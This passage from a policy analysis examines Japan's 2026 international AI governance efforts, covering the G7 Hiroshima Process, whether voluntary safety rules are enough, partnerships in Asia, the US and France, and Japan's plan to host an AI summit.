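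On 25 November, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that Japan's revised national security documents, due by the end of the year, would set the aim of ranking behind only the United States and China in AI. The documents will also call for less reliance on other countries' AI and for technology that makes Japan indispensable to others. These goals are understandable after Japan's eight-week wait for Claude Mythos in the spring.

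### The G7 statement and the September call

Japan was not among the countries that launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, and it does not appear to have joined since. The government seems to have given no reason.

Japan may not have signed because the call conflicts with its approach. Mandatory testing would be awkward for Japan, whose own AI law has no penalties, and a new international institution could compete with the Hiroshima Process. 春夏冬 makes a related point about the G7. Governments would have to decide the design and leadership of a new body from scratch, whereas Japan could contribute an arrangement it already runs if they used existing ones. Japan may also have been unwilling to sign without the United States.

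The G7 digital ministers' approach at their online meeting on 20 October suited Japan better. The French chair's statement lists the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work that governments could use. The ministers discussed how developers could reduce risks at every stage, including before release, and the chair recorded a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. Japan's communications minister, Fujii, told the meeting that the Hiroshima Process had to respond nimbly to new risks.

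The statement also covers both dangers that Takaichi named three weeks later. It describes cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse by malicious actors. The G7's wording therefore probably influenced her mention of loss of control.

The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem, run by digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. If an AI agent attacked a bank's network, all four might have reason to handle it. The high-level group that the ministers considered could coordinate them, but so far it is only an option.

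### Whether voluntary rules are enough

The case against voluntary rules is that they work worst where the danger is greatest. Careless developers can choose not to report to the OECD, as can criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines, so the reports will come mostly from developers with good safeguards. A report on a company's procedures is also of little help during a loss of control, such as when an agent gets into someone else's server.

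Some Japanese politicians want to go much further than binding rules on testing. According to 春夏冬, Communist Party members of parliament asked the government to urge other countries to pause or ban development of the most advanced AI. The G7 has not taken up the idea, and Takaichi, who wants Japan to build more AI, is very unlikely to do so.

Defenders of the Japanese approach reply that voluntary rules keep more countries and companies involved. The United States is the best evidence. It stayed out of the 2025 Paris statement, the September call and the Paris Call, but it belongs to the G7, which created the Hiroshima Process, and it took part in the October meeting. Thirty-one developers have answered the OECD's latest questions, while the Paris Call began with ten companies at most. Rules with penalties might have more effect on the companies they cover, but no international agreement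 of that kind now covers American developers.

This reply is convincing for some purposes. Common questions, shared terms for incidents and regular contact between officials become more useful as more people take part, and none of them burdens a developer much. The reply is much weaker when a developer has to do something burdensome, such as delay a release or tell a foreign government about a breach. Three years of voluntary cooperation have produced more members and a better questionnaire, but developers still have no firm duty to do either of these things.

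Japan could get more out of its approach without fines, because the government is also a customer. It is bringing about 180,000 officials into its generative AI programme, and the July plan already mentions procurement as a way to make AI more trustworthy and transparent. Ministries could make contracts for frontier models conditional on the supplier filing a Hiroshima report and promising to report serious incidents within a few days. Japan's bargaining power is limited, but losing the whole government as a customer would matter even to a large developer.

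### The Indo-Pacific policy and Asian partners

For AI, the "evolved" free and open Indo-Pacific policy in Takaichi's November speech mostly means infrastructure. In a foreign policy speech in Hanoi on 2 May, she argued that the age of AI and data urgently needed communications networks that could carry far more traffic. She offered Japanese support for undersea cables, satellites, all-optical networks and Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with equipment from different makers. She named the plan the "FOIP Digital Corridor", after the policy's initials, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026).

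The communications ministry has asked for 23.2 billion yen for the corridor in the 2027 budget, more than two and a half times AISI's supplementary budget. Better networks would help Asian countries use AI and give them an alternative to Chinese suppliers. But they would do little about either of the dangers in Takaichi's speech, because undersea cables carry attacks as quickly as other traffic.

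Japan's policy also includes helping other countries build and govern their own AI. In October 2025 it proposed a joint initiative to the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers shared projects on social problems, help with strategies and laws, and cooperation through the Hiroshima Process. Japan and the Philippines signed a separate statement of intent on 28 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan and Philippines signed joint statement of intent*. Japan faces competition in this work from China, which in July 2025 announced support for developing countries and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

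India, a larger partner, agreed an AI initiative with Japan in August 2025, and officials held a first strategic dialogue in Mumbai and Bengaluru in April 2026. The two prime ministers later said in the *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that they wanted to make both countries more resilient and competitive in AI.

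The talks with South Korea are closest to the subject of Takaichi's speech. Officials met in Seoul on 21 October for a second round and discussed frontier AI, safety and security, and the Hiroshima Process. They agreed to keep meeting regularly, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席*. The officials were division heads, far below prime ministers, but they could work out how to pass on a warning. South Korea was not on the guest list in Paris, so Japan's own channel to Seoul fills a small gap.

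### The United States

Japan's AI relationship with the United States is mostly about technology and money. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* that Japan's trade minister expected AI and chips to feature prominently in the next round of projects under the country's $550 billion US investment pact. Japan therefore plans to pay for American AI infrastructure while trying to depend less on foreign AI. The two aims are compatible if the investment gives Japanese suppliers a secure place in the industry, but it could also tie Japan more closely to American companies.

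On safety, Japan and the United States have agreed to work together on industry standards, and AISI exchanges views on testing with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day Dario Amodei visited Takaichi. They agreed to share information on evaluating models and to develop tools for measuring models' abilities and risks. The memorandum may be more useful to Japan than another declaration, though the Cabinet Office's account doesn't mention any right to test a model before release.

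### Three sets of talks with France

Macron's visit to Tokyo produced the broadest agreement. *Japan-France Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, records that Takaichi told him on 1 April that European and Indo-Pacific security were closely connected. The leaders signed a general statement and also issued one on AI. The AI statement covers three areas:

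- international governance in line with the Hiroshima Process;
- research, supply chains and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- help for other countries in building up their AI skills.

They also set up the high-level dialogue that was first held in June. They stressed the need to cooperate more on the risks from AI models, but according to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary, the section on safety did not commit them to joint tests or a system for sharing warnings. Part of the motive may have been to depend less on China, an aim of both governments according to a Nikkei report that Seo (2026) cited shortly before the visit.

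In the general statement, the leaders promised to cooperate more closely against cyber threats and the uncontrolled spread of commercial hacking tools. Officials followed up on 19 October by holding the two countries' eighth cyber consultation, the first in almost three years, in Tokyo. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, police and defence ministry took part, as did France's cybersecurity agency. They compared strategies, discussed helping other countries to defend themselves, and agreed to continue the consultations. As 春夏冬 (2026) pointed out in *日仏サイバー協議、約3年ぶりに東京で開催 4月の首脳声明受け8回目*, the Japanese announcement lists no joint document, specific project or date for the next consultation. Some details may be confidential, since the two governments would be unlikely to announce which attackers they were tracking.

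A different group of officials met in Tokyo on 5 November, four days before Macron's meeting, for a dialogue on digital policy. Their agenda covered mobile networks, AI security, quantum technology and protecting young people online. The AI security item was listed simply as "AI" at the previous meeting, in December 2024, and the new title reflects the same shift towards security that happened in France. On this item, Japan described the Hiroshima Process and its own security work, and France described its framework for trustworthy AI and the results of the G7 ministers' meeting. According to 日本時事新聞, they announced no new agreement or joint project. They plan to meet again in 2027, though the 2026 meeting was about a year late.

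By the time Takaichi spoke on 9 November, Japan and France had three working channels but had announced very little joint work on AI security. In addition to its high-level dialogue with France, Japan agreed on 28 October to set up one with Germany, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

### The plan for a summit

Takaichi announced the plan on 19 December 2025, when she told government agencies to work towards holding an AI summit in Japan as early as possible. The summit would bring together officials and researchers from around the world to discuss issues such as the risks of AI, according to the Jiji Press report *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*.

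Takaichi started from a weak position because Japan had kept a low profile at the earlier summits. The Cabinet Office's paper compares in-person attendance at the first three summits by the G7 countries, the EU, India, South Korea and China. Of these, only Japan never sent a leader or a full minister. Its prime minister joined the first summit by video and sent a recorded message to the second, while parliamentary vice-ministers represented the country in person.

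The same paper gives a target of 2028 or later, because Switzerland had already claimed 2027. Officials planned to use the New Delhi summit in February to find out which other countries were interested. Takaichi repeated her offer in a video message to that summit, and by 21 February the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would host in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). In April, a proposal from Takaichi's party still called for a summit in Japan in 2028, as Asia Business Daily reported in *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*.

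The government still wants to host the summit. In July Takaichi told her AI minister, Onoda, to coordinate quickly with other countries, and the aim went into the basic plan a few days later. The same month, a Japanese vice-minister repeated it at a UN meeting on AI governance. As of early December 2026, Japan firmly intends to host and has Macron's support, but no year, city or theme has been announced.

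If the series stays annual, the next year without a host is 2029. Japan could host sooner by sharing 2028 with the Emirates, since co-hosting is common and the Emirates will co-chair the 2027 summit with Switzerland. Japan could also host a second summit in 2028, since the Seoul summit came only six months after Bletchley. An event outside the series would be easier to schedule but might attract fewer leaders.

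The theme may be harder to settle than the year. Japan usually talks about "trustworthy AI", but the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 already has the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A summit about the two dangers Takaichi named would stand out more than another one about trust. The Cabinet Office's early list of hoped-for benefits is mostly about Japan: raising the country's profile, spreading the Hiroshima Process, attracting foreign companies and investment, and getting the public interested in AI. Officials wrote it before Claude Mythos and the summer's incidents, so they may want a different one now.

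Japan could propose a common form for reporting AI incidents before any summit, when the Friends Group meets in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027.
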